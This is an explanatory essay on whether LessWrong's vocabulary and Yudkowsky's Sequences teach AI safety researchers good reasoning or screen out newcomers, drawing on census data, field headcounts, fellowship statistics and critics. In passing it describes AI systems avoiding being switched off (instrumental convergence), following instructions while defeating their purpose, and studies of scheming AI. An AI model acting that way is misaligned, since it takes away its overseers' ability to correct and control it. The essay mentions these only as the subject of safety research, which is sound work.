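# Rationalist vocabulary and the Sequences in AI safety: do they teach good reasoning or keep newcomers out?

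## The words, the texts and the field that inherited them

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including people losing control of it. Much of the field grew up around LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. People who entered the field through the forum brought its vocabulary with them. They "steelman" a view before they attack it, look for the "crux" of a disagreement, and "update" when new evidence arrives. They also brought a reading list headed by the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

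Newcomers now also arrive from computer science departments and government, and there is no reason to expect them to have read these texts. People in the field disagree about how useful the vocabulary and texts are. Some think they teach habits that the work badly needs, while others think they mostly separate insiders from outsiders.

### LessWrong and the Sequences

Yudkowsky, an American writer with no university degree, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He wanted people to think clearly about machines smarter than themselves, but found that arguments on the subject kept failing because of how people reasoned about anything unfamiliar. He decided to write about reasoning first. From 2006 he posted essays on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, publishing about one a day for long stretches. In 2009 he moved them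 to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post. He temporarily barred discussion of AI there, which kept the early forum focused on reasoning.

A "sequence" is a run of posts on one theme. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, which Yudkowsky called "probably the most important core sequence in Less Wrong", deals with explanations that sound like knowledge but predict nothing. *A Human's Guide to Words* is about the ways definitions mislead. Other sequences cover cognitive biases, probability, evolution, quantum mechanics and ethics. Yudkowsky discusses AI throughout, often indirectly. One essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes a device that can make any concrete statement come true. Its owner wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her clear. Telling a powerful machine exactly what one wants later became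 a central problem of AI safety.

In 2015 MIRI published an edited version of the essays as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It has more than 300 essays in six parts and is roughly 600,000 words long, which takes about forty hours to read at 250 words a minute. In the preface, Yudkowsky lists what he thought he had got wrong, starting with the fact that he had explained the theory of good reasoning when the hard part was practising it.

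According to *PSA*, a post on the forum, new users often told the LessWrong team that they vaguely meant to read the Sequences but were put off by the length, and they assumed that the essays only worked in order. Seven of the eight readers polled for the post said the essays work out of order, and the eighth thought that order mattered only within a single sequence. The forum's staff now offer a shorter introduction, the Highlights, a selection of about fifty essays on common errors of thought, what counts as evidence, how words go wrong and why any of it is worth the effort. The opening note of *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025), a discussion page on the forum, directs newcomers to the Highlights first.

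LessWrong users run a census in most years, and the 2024 one included a question about how much of the Sequences they had read. Of the 270 people who answered it, 111 (41%) said they had read all or nearly all of them, and another 63 had read about half or three quarters. Thirteen picked the Highlights option. Eighteen knew of the Sequences but had never looked at them, and eight had never heard of them.

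These figures very likely overstate how much the forum's users in general have read. The census is voluntary, and it drew 279 people, compared with 3,083 in 2016. About 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which the organiser attributed to the kind of person who fills in a census. The figures also rely on respondents' memory of what they read, and they don't measure whether the reading helped them.

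By then an organisation was addressing Yudkowsky's complaint about theory and practice. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others started the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit, in Berkeley in 2012 to teach reasoning as a skill in workshops lasting several days. In goal factoring, a typical CFAR technique, a person lists the aims an activity serves, then asks whether something else would serve each of them better. In the forum's 2024 census, 18 of 269 respondents had attended a full workshop, so most users who know the techniques probably learned them from write-ups and from each other.

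### From a forum to a field

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, modern alignment research grew from Yudkowsky's work. Many of today's most prominent researchers credit their decision to join to his writing, specifically his writing on catastrophic risk and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Neither is quite the same as the Sequences. The novel was also the most common way into LessWrong in the 2024 census, at 22% of respondents.

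Academics contributed too. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most of their colleagues regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. LessWrong gave researchers who cared about it somewhere else to talk.

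Many alignment researchers still publish on LessWrong first, or only there, and get detailed comments within days. In 2018 the LessWrong team added the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical work. A person can join only if existing members place "significant trust" in them, and one way to earn it is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough.

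The field's money came mostly from effective altruism (EA), a neighbouring movement that aims to do the most good by evidence and argument. EA began with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and came to rank AI among its top concerns earlier than almost any other source of funds. By Transformer's count, the best-known funder with EA ties, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Donors from the same circle pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers.

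EA and the rationalist community, meaning the people and institutions gathered around LessWrong, overlap but are distinct. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. Still, someone could read LessWrong as a student, win a grant from an EA funder, train in Berkeley and take a first job, all among people who talk about "updating".

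Nobody seems to have asked a proper sample of AI safety researchers whether they have read the Sequences, so it is unclear whether most have. The census provides weak evidence, since 62 of its respondents counted themselves members of the AI alignment community. But people can belong to that community without doing the research, and researchers who never visit LessWrong had little chance of seeing the census.

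### The words

To steelman is to state the strongest version of a view you disagree with. Someone might say, "Before I talk you out of the boat, let me steelman it: you'd sail every weekend, and your brother would pay half." The word reverses "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's case that a debater sets up because it is easy to refute. It spread from LessWrong and related blogs in the early 2010s, though it isn't clear who coined it. Philosophers had long recommended a similar practice, the principle of charity.

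A person's crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change their position on the question in dispute. Someone deciding whether to move house might say, "My crux is the commute. If the train takes under half an hour, I'm happy to move." English already had the phrase "the crux of the matter", but CFAR gave the word its narrower sense through an exercise called "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a single question whose answer would change both their minds.

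To update is to change one's degree of belief in response to evidence, as in "The lights are on, so I've updated towards the shop being open." The verb comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and uses Bayes's theorem, an eighteenth-century rule, to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change it. The Sequences rely on that theorem throughout, and their readers brought the verb into ordinary conversation, where they mostly use it without calculating anything.

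None of these words is specific to AI. AI safety also has technical terms for things that AI systems might do or that might happen because of them. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about whether it would last weeks or decades. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. These terms are also unfamiliar to outsiders, including many AI experts. Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence.

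The two vocabularies are easy to confuse because they came out of the same forum. The glossary that LessWrong users compiled for newcomers has "update" and "steel man" on the same page as "FOOM", a comic-book sound effect used for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, and "Beisutsukai", a fictional secret society of Bayesians. But an objection to one kind of word may not apply to the other. A newcomer who has to learn "instrumental convergence" is learning part of the subject, as a medical student does with "ischaemia". It is much less clear that she learns anything from "crux" that she could not have learned from "what would change your mind?", and most of the dispute is about words like "crux".

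Jargon, used here as a neutral term, means words that a group uses and outsiders do not readily understand. Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person holds a set of claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them turn out to be true. A norm is a group's expectation about how its members reason and argue, for instance that people who lose a bet admit it in public. A person can be well calibrated alone, but a norm needs other people who notice when someone breaks it, and a shared word may make the breach easier to point out.

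Signalling is showing that one belongs or has standing by using a word or reference, whatever else it conveys. Screening is selecting who enters or advances, on purpose or not, by a requirement that some people cannot or will not meet. Suppose a job candidate says she has "updated" on something, and the interviewer, who talks the same way, warms to her. Even if she meant only that she had changed her mind, her word still worked as a signal. If the next candidate loses out for not talking this way, the interviewer is also using the vocabulary to screen, perhaps without realizing it. A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joined them, not by what membership did to them. If LessWrong users turned out to be unusually well calibrated, one explanation would be that well-calibrated people enjoy LessWrong.

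### A field outgrowing its forum

In 2022 an estimated 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. In a field that small, where many people knew each other, it did little harm to assume that everyone had read the same essays. By September 2025 the same estimate had risen to about 600 in technical work and 500 in the other areas, spread over more than a hundred organisations.

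These numbers are rough because they come from lists of known safety organisations, with headcounts estimated from websites. Some of the growth is probably due to better counting, since later editions have also revised the early years upwards. The lists miss people who work on safety at organisations that don't advertise it. Staff at some of the listed organisations also disputed their own entries, some as too low and others as too high. Russell's centre at Berkeley was listed with 10 people, but one member counted about 18, while a Cambridge institute was listed with 25, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on safety. The numbers inside the AI companies still look small. In March 2026, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety there might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

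As of April 2026, training fellowships expected to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people over the year, about twice as many as the whole field had employed the previous autumn. Many of them will not find jobs in the field or will not stay, but very recent starters may soon make up most of the people who have ever trained for this work.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, shows the change most clearly. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and about a third of applicants were accepted. Transformer reports that applications then rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. The programme has since moved to three cohorts a year, and for its first autumn intake MATS (2026)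 added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, which should draw people from a wider range of backgrounds.

MATS screens applicants deliberately. In its largest track, for experimental work, the published scoring formula gives half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. It gives no credit for having read LessWrong, although experience close to the mentors' topics does count in an applicant's favour. Mentors make the final selection. They ranked only 189 of the 804 applicants who reached them, and we can't tell from the formula what the mentors were looking for.

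Safety research has meanwhile spread to venues that LessWrong does not control, where researchers can publish without ever having read the forum. Major machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 370 in 2024, or 4.2% of all papers accepted that year.

### Where people disagree

There are three main views of the words and texts the field inherited. The first is that the essays explain how to reason well, and that saying "crux" or "update" prompts speakers to do what the word describes. The second is that the words and texts mainly mark who belongs, so if people in the field listen for them, it will lose capable people who talk differently. The third is that the field should keep the ideas but drop the words, teaching calibration and openness to being wrong in language that any scientist or civil servant could follow.

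They disagree on four questions. Do people who read the Sequences reason better as a result? Are the terms more exact than plain English? Does the vocabulary turn capable people away, or do those people leave for other reasons? If the field dropped the terms, would the habits of reasoning survive among thousands of newcomers who had never learned those terms?

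## The case that the words and texts teach good habits of reasoning

Defenders of the words and texts argue that they help groups reason carefully, though most agree that knowing a word does not make anyone a better thinker. Careful reasoning takes effort, and most people skip it most of the time. Members of a group who know the same habits by name, and have read the same explanations of them, can get each other to make the effort more often. Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR instructor, called such a culture "endothermic" in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) because, like a chemical reaction that absorbs heat, it needs a steady supply of energy. Without one, people go back to talking as they do on the rest of the internet.

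### Asking for a habit by name

Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether a company should delay releasing an AI model. One gives five reasons for a delay. The other rebuts the third, she defends it, and half an hour later they are still on the third reason, which neither cares much about. If both know the word "crux", either one can stop and ask, "What is your crux?" If she answers honestly, she will name a belief that would change her mind ("If outside testers had tried to hack with it and failed, I'd be happy to release it"), say that several things would have to change, or admit that nothing would move her. Any of these answers helps more than a sixth reason, and if she dodges the question, both will notice.

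On this account, the word helps them notice the problem, because people spot a mistake more readily once they have a name for it. It also makes the request short enough to fit into a conversation. Because both of them learned the word as part of a practice they approve of, the question sounds routine and she feels obliged to answer, whereas "Why do you even believe that?" might have sounded like an attack.

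That obligation exists only if the group accepts it, and Sabien tried to write the terms down. Under his ten guidelines, speakers should say nothing straightforwardly false, separate what they observed from what they inferred, make clear how confident they are, and let other people retract a badly worded claim. He wants rationalists to be "open to requests" on each of these, and to take a polite request to restate a claim as a friendly act. In his sample requests, a listener asks whether the speaker meant something literally, what they actually saw, or at what odds they would bet on it. He mentions a group that agreed an outcome had "a very real chance" of happening, but later interviews showed that one member had meant 20% and another 80%.

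Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, liked Sabien's list but thought of the basics differently, so he wrote his own, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). He relies more on the vocabulary. One of his rules is to concentrate on cruxes, which he distinguishes from premises. His cruxes for "it's raining" include "I'm not dreaming". Nobody reasons from "I'm not dreaming" to "it's raining", but if he found out he was dreaming, he would change his mind about the rain. A person can also give up a premise and keep the conclusion if other reasons still support it. When someone raises an objection that doesn't touch a crux, Bensinger advises saying so, explaining why, and telling them what would change your mind.

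Another of his rules involves "taboo", a technique from the Sequences in which a speaker restates a thought without a particular word. His example is someone who says that psychedelic therapy isn't "a very EA research area". Asked to taboo "EA", they might say that it isn't one of the twenty most cost-effective ways to make the future better. The rationalist vocabulary therefore includes a term for restating ideas without jargon, which is some defence against the charge that rationalists use jargon to avoid being clear.

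One reader complained that Bensinger's style would go badly outside the community, because a phrase like "my model of you says you believe X" would confuse ordinary people or strike them as pretentious. Bensinger replied that "adopt weird jargon" was not on his list and that people could follow all ten rules without any. This is a large concession, because if people can follow the rules in plain English, the vocabulary is at most a convenience, and the case for it depends on how much easier it is to ask for a habit in one word than in a sentence.

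Neither list comes with much evidence. Sabien made his by naming about a dozen people he considered unusually good communicators, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and Galef, and writing down what made them stand out. He estimates that they do these things two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user, but he doesn't report counting anything. He may have described the style of a circle he already admired. He also predicts that an average member of the public who practised the guidelines for a month would think more clearly, which somebody could test. Bensinger relies mostly on experience, saying the norms "just seem to work better in practice".

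Sabien's post also met resistance within the forum. One user compared it to a sign that somebody had put up in a shared garden without asking. Regulars would know they could ignore it, but newcomers would assume they had to obey. Sabien said he had been aware of that reaction and had considered putting his own name in the title. *Guidelines for productive discussions*, by another member, rewrote the rules for beginners because Sabien's version probably wouldn't have made sense to that member when starting out.

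### Why the words need the texts

Sabien opens his post by warning that shorthand can mislead novices. Experts can use a short phrase to remind each other of something complicated they already understand, but a novice who hears the same phrase finds it perfectly clear, builds the wrong idea from it, and extrapolates with confidence. People who defend the vocabulary usually defend the reading list as well, because a newcomer who learns to say "update" from colleagues hasn't yet learned the concept behind the word.

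A newcomer to Berkeley who posts as Akash described something like this in 2022. In the months since his move, he had heard friends and colleagues cite biases, praise Bayes's theorem and say things like "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". He then read the Highlights, 49 essays in the edition he used, expecting a refresher. He found plenty of new material, and many ideas he had picked up socially became "much crisper". For instance, he already knew that dissent was hard, but he took from the essay *Lonely Dissent* the idea that being the first to dissent feels less like wearing black to school than like turning up in a clown suit.

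Someone who knows only the slogan about absence of evidence knows which way to revise a belief, and the essays can teach them how far. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your neighbour is at home. When she is home, there is a 60% chance that you hear her piano at this hour, and when she is out you never do. Tonight you hear nothing. She could be home and not playing (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), or she could be out (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). By Bayes's theorem, the chance that she is home is now 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If she played just 10% of the time, the same silence would lower the chance only to about 47%.

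The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* adds that nobody can honestly expect evidence to move their beliefs, on average, in a particular direction. Before listening, you had a 30% chance of hearing the piano, which would have raised your estimate to 100%, and a 70% chance of silence, which lowers it to 29%. Weighted by their chances, these average to the 50% you started with. If you are sure that next month's news will make you more worried about AI, you should be more worried already.

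Akash is one person, and he was describing how clear the ideas felt just after he finished reading. He also wrote a few sentences about every essay to help him remember it, which probably accounts for some of the benefit. Still, his account is useful because he had already absorbed the culture, so he would have had little to gain if the essays taught only insider vocabulary.

### Inferential distance

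Shared reading might also save people from explaining everything from the beginning. Yudkowsky made the underlying argument in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Early humans, he wrote, lived in bands of at most 200 people without writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis was. He thinks people still expect any new claim to be about one step away from what they already know. In modern subjects it may be dozens of steps away, and both speaker and listener misinterpret the confusion that follows.

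LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts one person must share with another before getting a point across. In Yudkowsky's main example, a biologist tells people that evolution is the simplest explanation of the facts. To a physicist, who learned the history of science from Newton to Einstein, this is a powerful argument. Someone without that history hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist seems to think it settles the matter. The listener concludes that the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist concludes that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky offers no evidence for his claim about prehistoric bands, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

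A newcomer might ask why the makers of a powerful AI couldn't simply tell it to do something good. A full answer has to explain that any instruction leaves out most of what the speaker cares about, that a system can follow the words while defeating their purpose, and that a more capable system will find more ways of doing so. Someone who has read the story of the wish that blew up a burning building already knows all of this. Two people who have read it can start with the harder question of what to do about the problem.

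Some readers also found the concept itself useful. One reader of *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* had been only vaguely aware of the problem, and later claimed to use the idea almost every time they communicated with anyone.

The time saved has to be weighed against the forty hours it takes to read the whole book, which would cover 120 explanations of twenty minutes each, and the reading saves nothing in a conversation with someone who hasn't done it. Yudkowsky advises speakers to start from "what the audience already knows or accepts" and to go further back than seems necessary, so a researcher who briefs a minister and tells her to read the Sequences has ignored his advice. The essay can also make experts complacent. One LessWrong user concluded, on rereading it, that when an expert's argument seems to have a gap, the listener is probably missing some background. That is a sensible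 assumption for a beginner, but an expert whose argument does have a gap can use it to dismiss the beginner's objection.

### The "Read the Sequences" debate

Around the end of 2022, the pseudonymous user Quadratic Reciprocity posted "Read the Sequences" on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. They had noticed that people who came to EA through university groups often dismissed rationalist writing as weird or unimportant, and they thought this was "a pretty big mistake".

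Much of the post describes how particular essays helped its author. When the author ran an introductory course on effective altruism, participants sometimes raised criticisms the author had never considered. A convincing reply would come to mind at once, and the author would feel very rational. They learned from the Sequences to recognise this as rationalisation, which means finding arguments for a conclusion already reached. Essays on giving up a belief also helped when the author began to doubt their religion, because they made it easier to say "oops" and move on.

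Quadratic Reciprocity also cited an estimate by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that only about fifty people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't consider clearly flawed. Many more people can repeat such a case than can construct one, and Quadratic Reciprocity thought that *Cached Thoughts*, an essay about repeating stored answers without examining them, would help. But Shah's estimate can also count against the Sequences. If a good part of the field had read them by then, as seems likely, reading them was not enough for most people to meet his standard.

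The commenters disagreed about nearly everything else:

- One commenter worried that the Sequences convey "a somewhat packaged worldview". They preferred a list of other books, which included E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and *Superforecasting*.
- A defender of the Sequences, who had read most of that list, replied that it covered less than half of the ideas. None of the books, they said, really dealt with noticing one's own confusion, the subject of a whole sequence.
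- A philosophy student had been very impressed by the essays as a teenager. After reading more philosophy, they decided that Yudkowsky rarely engaged with the better criticisms of his favourite theories and tended to reinvent existing ones. What he calls "requiredism" is what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if physical laws determine what we do.
- A sceptical reader doubted that anyone could be an expert on so many subjects. Someone else answered that the essays won't make anyone an expert in evolutionary biology, but will show how a layman's knowledge of it bears on ordinary life.

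The same defender said that for someone who wants to start working on alignment, the Sequences are still "by far the best large thing to read". They complained that most of their alignment conversations with people who had arrived in the past five years consisted of summarising posts from the Sequences. Another commenter couldn't find a sequence about AI risk and suggested newer introductions, such as reports by the researchers Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The defender answered that the essays were written to teach the thinking behind worries about AI, and that in the second half every second or third one is quite plainly about alignment. A further commenter disliked most of the newer introductions because they give readers few chances to test what they believe.

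The claim about alignment is narrower than it first sounds. In early 2023 the defender allowed that some individual articles do particular things better, and praised the Sequences partly because nothing else was "textbook shaped". In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The remaining argument is that someone who learns how to reason about an unfamiliar problem will do better than someone who learns a list of known risks. That is plausible, but the defender's evidence is that newcomers who hadn't read the essays needed to hear their contents, and people who love a book tend to think others need what is in it.

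Quadratic Reciprocity later said that the post "got some flak" and that they weren't sure it had led more people to engage with the Sequences. But they stood by the recommendation "even more strongly", and would now suggest the Sequences or the Harry Potter novel to ambitious young people ahead of anything written by effective altruists.

### Are the Sequences out of date on AI?

Yudkowsky wrote most of the essays several years before deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, came to dominate AI research. A LessWrong user who had been there from the start called them "tragically flawed" for this reason. He found them well written and noble in their aims, but overconfident about how minds work.

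The critic traced the trouble to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who described the mind as many specialised programs, each evolved to solve a different problem. Yudkowsky drew on their work, and in a 2007 paper he accused AI researchers of "physics envy" for hoping that one simple process lay behind intelligence. The critic thinks those researchers turned out to be right, because neural networks with fairly simple learning rules now handle vision and language, and he believes the brain learns in much the same way. He argues that Yudkowsky's picture of the mind also shaped his essays on AI risk, especially *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future missing even one important part of human values could be worthless.

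Another user asked the critic which passage of the Sequences was false. He pointed to an essay that opens with a quotation from Tooby and Cosmides, and to the 2007 paper. This did not satisfy the other user, because although Yudkowsky had read those authors and broadly agreed with them (he thought they had gone slightly too far), that did not show a mistake in any particular essay. The critic then clarified that he objected to the background assumptions and their influence on alignment research. He did not object to the essays as advice on reasoning, and he credited them with teaching people to update on new evidence.

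His objection only slightly weakens the claim that the Sequences teach good habits, because the piano and biologist examples don't depend on how brains learn. It does more to weaken the recommendation to read them for alignment. Today's language models learn from human writing and pick up a great deal about what people value, which fits poorly with a picture of AI minds as utterly alien. A defender can answer that a system may know what people want and still not act on it, and that the story of the wish doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. But a newcomer who took the Sequences as her main introduction would still need the newer reading, because she would learn almost nothing from them about how companies train the systems she wants to make safe.

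### New terms for a new line of inquiry

Some defenders argue that a new field needs new words, citing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that scientists in an established field share a paradigm, meaning a set of problems, methods and model solutions, and that a new paradigm brings its own vocabulary. A LessWrong user borrowed his story about helium. Asked whether a single atom of helium is a molecule, a chemist says yes and a physicist says no, because they learned the word through different training. Since they use the same word, neither notices that they mean different things by it, as they would if each had a separate term.

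The same user applied this to "steelman". Philosophers of language use "principle of charity" for the rule that, to work out what a speaker means, one should assume the speaker is mostly making sense. In ordinary debate, people use it to mean being fair to opponents. Building a better argument than one's opponent made is different from both, so a new word avoids confusion. The user added that new words help against "idea inoculation", in which someone who has met a poor version of an idea later dismisses the good version. CFAR was slow to release its handbook partly because of this worry.

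The helium story does not support every term, however. "Crux" and "update" are ordinary English words to which rationalists gave narrower meanings, and the chemist and the physicist were confused because they used the same word with different meanings. An outsider who hears that a colleague has "updated" may think she has reversed her position when she has only raised her confidence from 40% to 45%. Kuhn's scientists had also learned what their terms meant by solving problems together. The user who cited Kuhn allowed that LessWrong may not yet have such a paradigm, but said that it should aspire to one. His opponent accepted that new ideas deserve new words, but replied that much of the forum's vocabulary has mainstream equivalents, which makes it "an unnecessary barrier".

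In another critic's experience, when a field produces more and more acronyms and jargon, its members have become more interested in talking to each other and establishing their rank than in making progress. He said the incentives favour obscure terms because mastering them distinguishes insiders from pretenders. He thought this was as true of rationalists as of any other group of clever, articulate people with a difficult subject, such as foreign policy experts.

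The user he was arguing with replied that a community can make it easy to suggest a word but hard to get it adopted, so that more suggestions mean tougher competition and better words survive. A good term may make a community harder to join while making its ideas easier to learn, and this user said they cared more about the subculture's progress than about its breadth. Some people go further and think the barrier is useful in itself. The user also believed that rationalists gain prestige largely by avoiding errors in reasoning, which should favour useful words over showy ones. They judged the record so far "remarkably good", though they thought "politics is the mind-killer", a slogan from the Sequences, had done more harm than good, and that people had stretched "Bayesian" too far.

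The two disagreed about what makes some words win out over others, and both offered only impressions. One rough check would be to see which terms in the forum's glossary have caught on among people with no wish to impress rationalists. "Steelman" would do well, since many journalists and podcasters now use it, but "Beisutsukai" would not.

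## The case that they mark insiders and screen people out

People who dislike the vocabulary can accept that "crux" or "update" can be useful and still object to the other effects of a group talking this way. Suppose the job candidate whose interviewer warmed to her when she said she had "updated" picked up the word from two alignment researchers she lives with in Berkeley. Her rival has spent ten years in Manchester testing medical devices for faults. He changes his mind when the evidence changes, because patients could die if he didn't, but he has never heard anyone call that updating. The interviewer ends up thinking that she reasons more carefully than he does.

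Critics generalise from cases like this one. They argue that the dialect takes time to learn, and that people who already live or study near the community learn it most easily because they pick most of it up from friends. In their view, people then come to treat fluency as a sign of good judgement, so the field hires partly for proximity while everyone involved believes they are hiring for careful thought. It is fairly easy to show that the dialect takes time to learn and that proximity helps, but much harder to show that anyone mistakes fluency for judgement, which would require hiring records or experiments with jargon.

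### Learning the dialect

A newcomer can learn the definitions in an afternoon, but fluency takes longer because regular users also refer to essays by title. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* compares the site to a mathematics conference, where people assume that everyone knows calculus. It lists three concepts that users expect newcomers to know. Conservation of Expected Evidence is the rule behind the piano example. Making Beliefs Pay Rent is the idea that a belief ought to tell you what you will and won't observe. "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" means that animals follow the drives evolution gave them and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A statistician probably knows the rule about evidence already, and a biologist the point about drives, but neither would recognise the titles.

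LessWrong's staff strongly encourage newcomers to read the Sequences. The book version takes forty hours to read, which is about six weeks for a student with a free hour every evening and nine months for a parent with a full-time job and one free hour a week. Fluency may take less time, though. One LessWrong user who had read about a fifth of the Sequences, mostly the best-known parts and roughly a weekend's reading, claimed to recognise every idea and technique that came up in the forum's posts.

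Sheon Han, who read rationalist blogs from 2015 onwards but never joined the forum, writes in *Rat Traps* (2024) that you can often spot a writer from this world by words like "Bayesian" and by the habit of thanking friends for reading a draft. Han blames the members who parrot the terms more than the terms themselves. Like birdwatchers, Han says, they compete to show how long they can pay attention to the group's favourite topics. The reading list has also grown beyond Yudkowsky to include what Han calls a "shadow canon" of books that everyone in these circles seems to cite, such as *Seeing Like a State* and *The Power Broker*.

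This is decent evidence that the words work as signals, since a reader can infer from them which communities a writer has spent time in. But Han was writing about blogs, and an employer who can recognise an insider won't necessarily hire her.

### A field that recruits, funds and publishes its own

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the field sustains itself in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a paper in the journal *First Monday*. Ahmed had presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace the origins of three ideas that brought its members together: effective altruism, existential risk (threats that could destroy humanity or its future) and AI safety itself.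 Then they examine four sites where members spread those ideas or add to them:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who taught her which problems matter also advise her on her career and produce the research she reads.

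This study is limited evidence that the vocabulary keeps people out. None of the four sites is the community's language. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community develops and maintains itself, and a description of insiders can't show how many outsiders gave up or why. Ahmed has also emphasized something else. According to the description of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, a podcast episode with her, she sees a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing, with much of it rooted in American hostility to China. The study does support the weaker claim that someone who enters through the forums would very likely absorb the vocabulary without trying, because they get ideas, contacts and career advice there together.

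The paper also comes from a critical tradition. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the introduction to the special issue in which the paper appeared, which argues that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. The paper also has its own jargon. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, another user complained of having trouble finding the main point.

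Transformer reached similar conclusions by interviewing researchers. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger had written on LessWrong that some of the forum's claims made established academics place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel very sure. One such claim is that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. Both remarks are about strange beliefs and excess confidence, and plain English would not make a claim more acceptable to an academic who thinks it is baseless.

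In 2023 Krueger also listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, others said they were too busy and nobody wanted to publish there, and others said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. Academics also require their own way of writing, and it keeps some safety researchers out of their conferences.

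Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team. He found it "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. He was screening by acquaintance, so a stranger fluent in rationalist vocabulary could still lose out to a friend who disliked it. Transformer also reports that Bay Area safety researchers nearly all have close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company.

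This insularity harms the research. Some academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists badly wanted apes to talk and over-interpreted what they saw. They warned that a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expect a danger may do the same. These authors would still be reviewing each other's work if they stopped using words like "crux".

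One reader of Transformer linked the field's institutions to its language, arguing that researchers speak mostly to each other and so have never developed a way of talking that works on anyone else. Climate scientists, the reader said, at least managed to make their findings understandable. If the reader is right, the odd vocabulary is mainly a result of the isolation.

### Whom the Sequences attract

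Critics also question whether the reading list selects the right people. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups on the edge of the rationalist community, several of which had become abusive. Brennan, a rationalist, thinks the Sequences implicitly promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can become brilliant, successful and happy and join the few people who will decide humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue, and that readers who come looking for that art find ordinary people whose techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a therapy workbook.

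Brennan thinks that promise appeals most to people with serious problems in their lives and to people who want a trustworthy authority to change how they think and then give them a role. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher Brennan interviewed, said that rationalists do hand over their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities". So an employer who counts having read the Sequences in an applicant's favor can't tell from it whether she thinks independently or wanted someone else to think for her.

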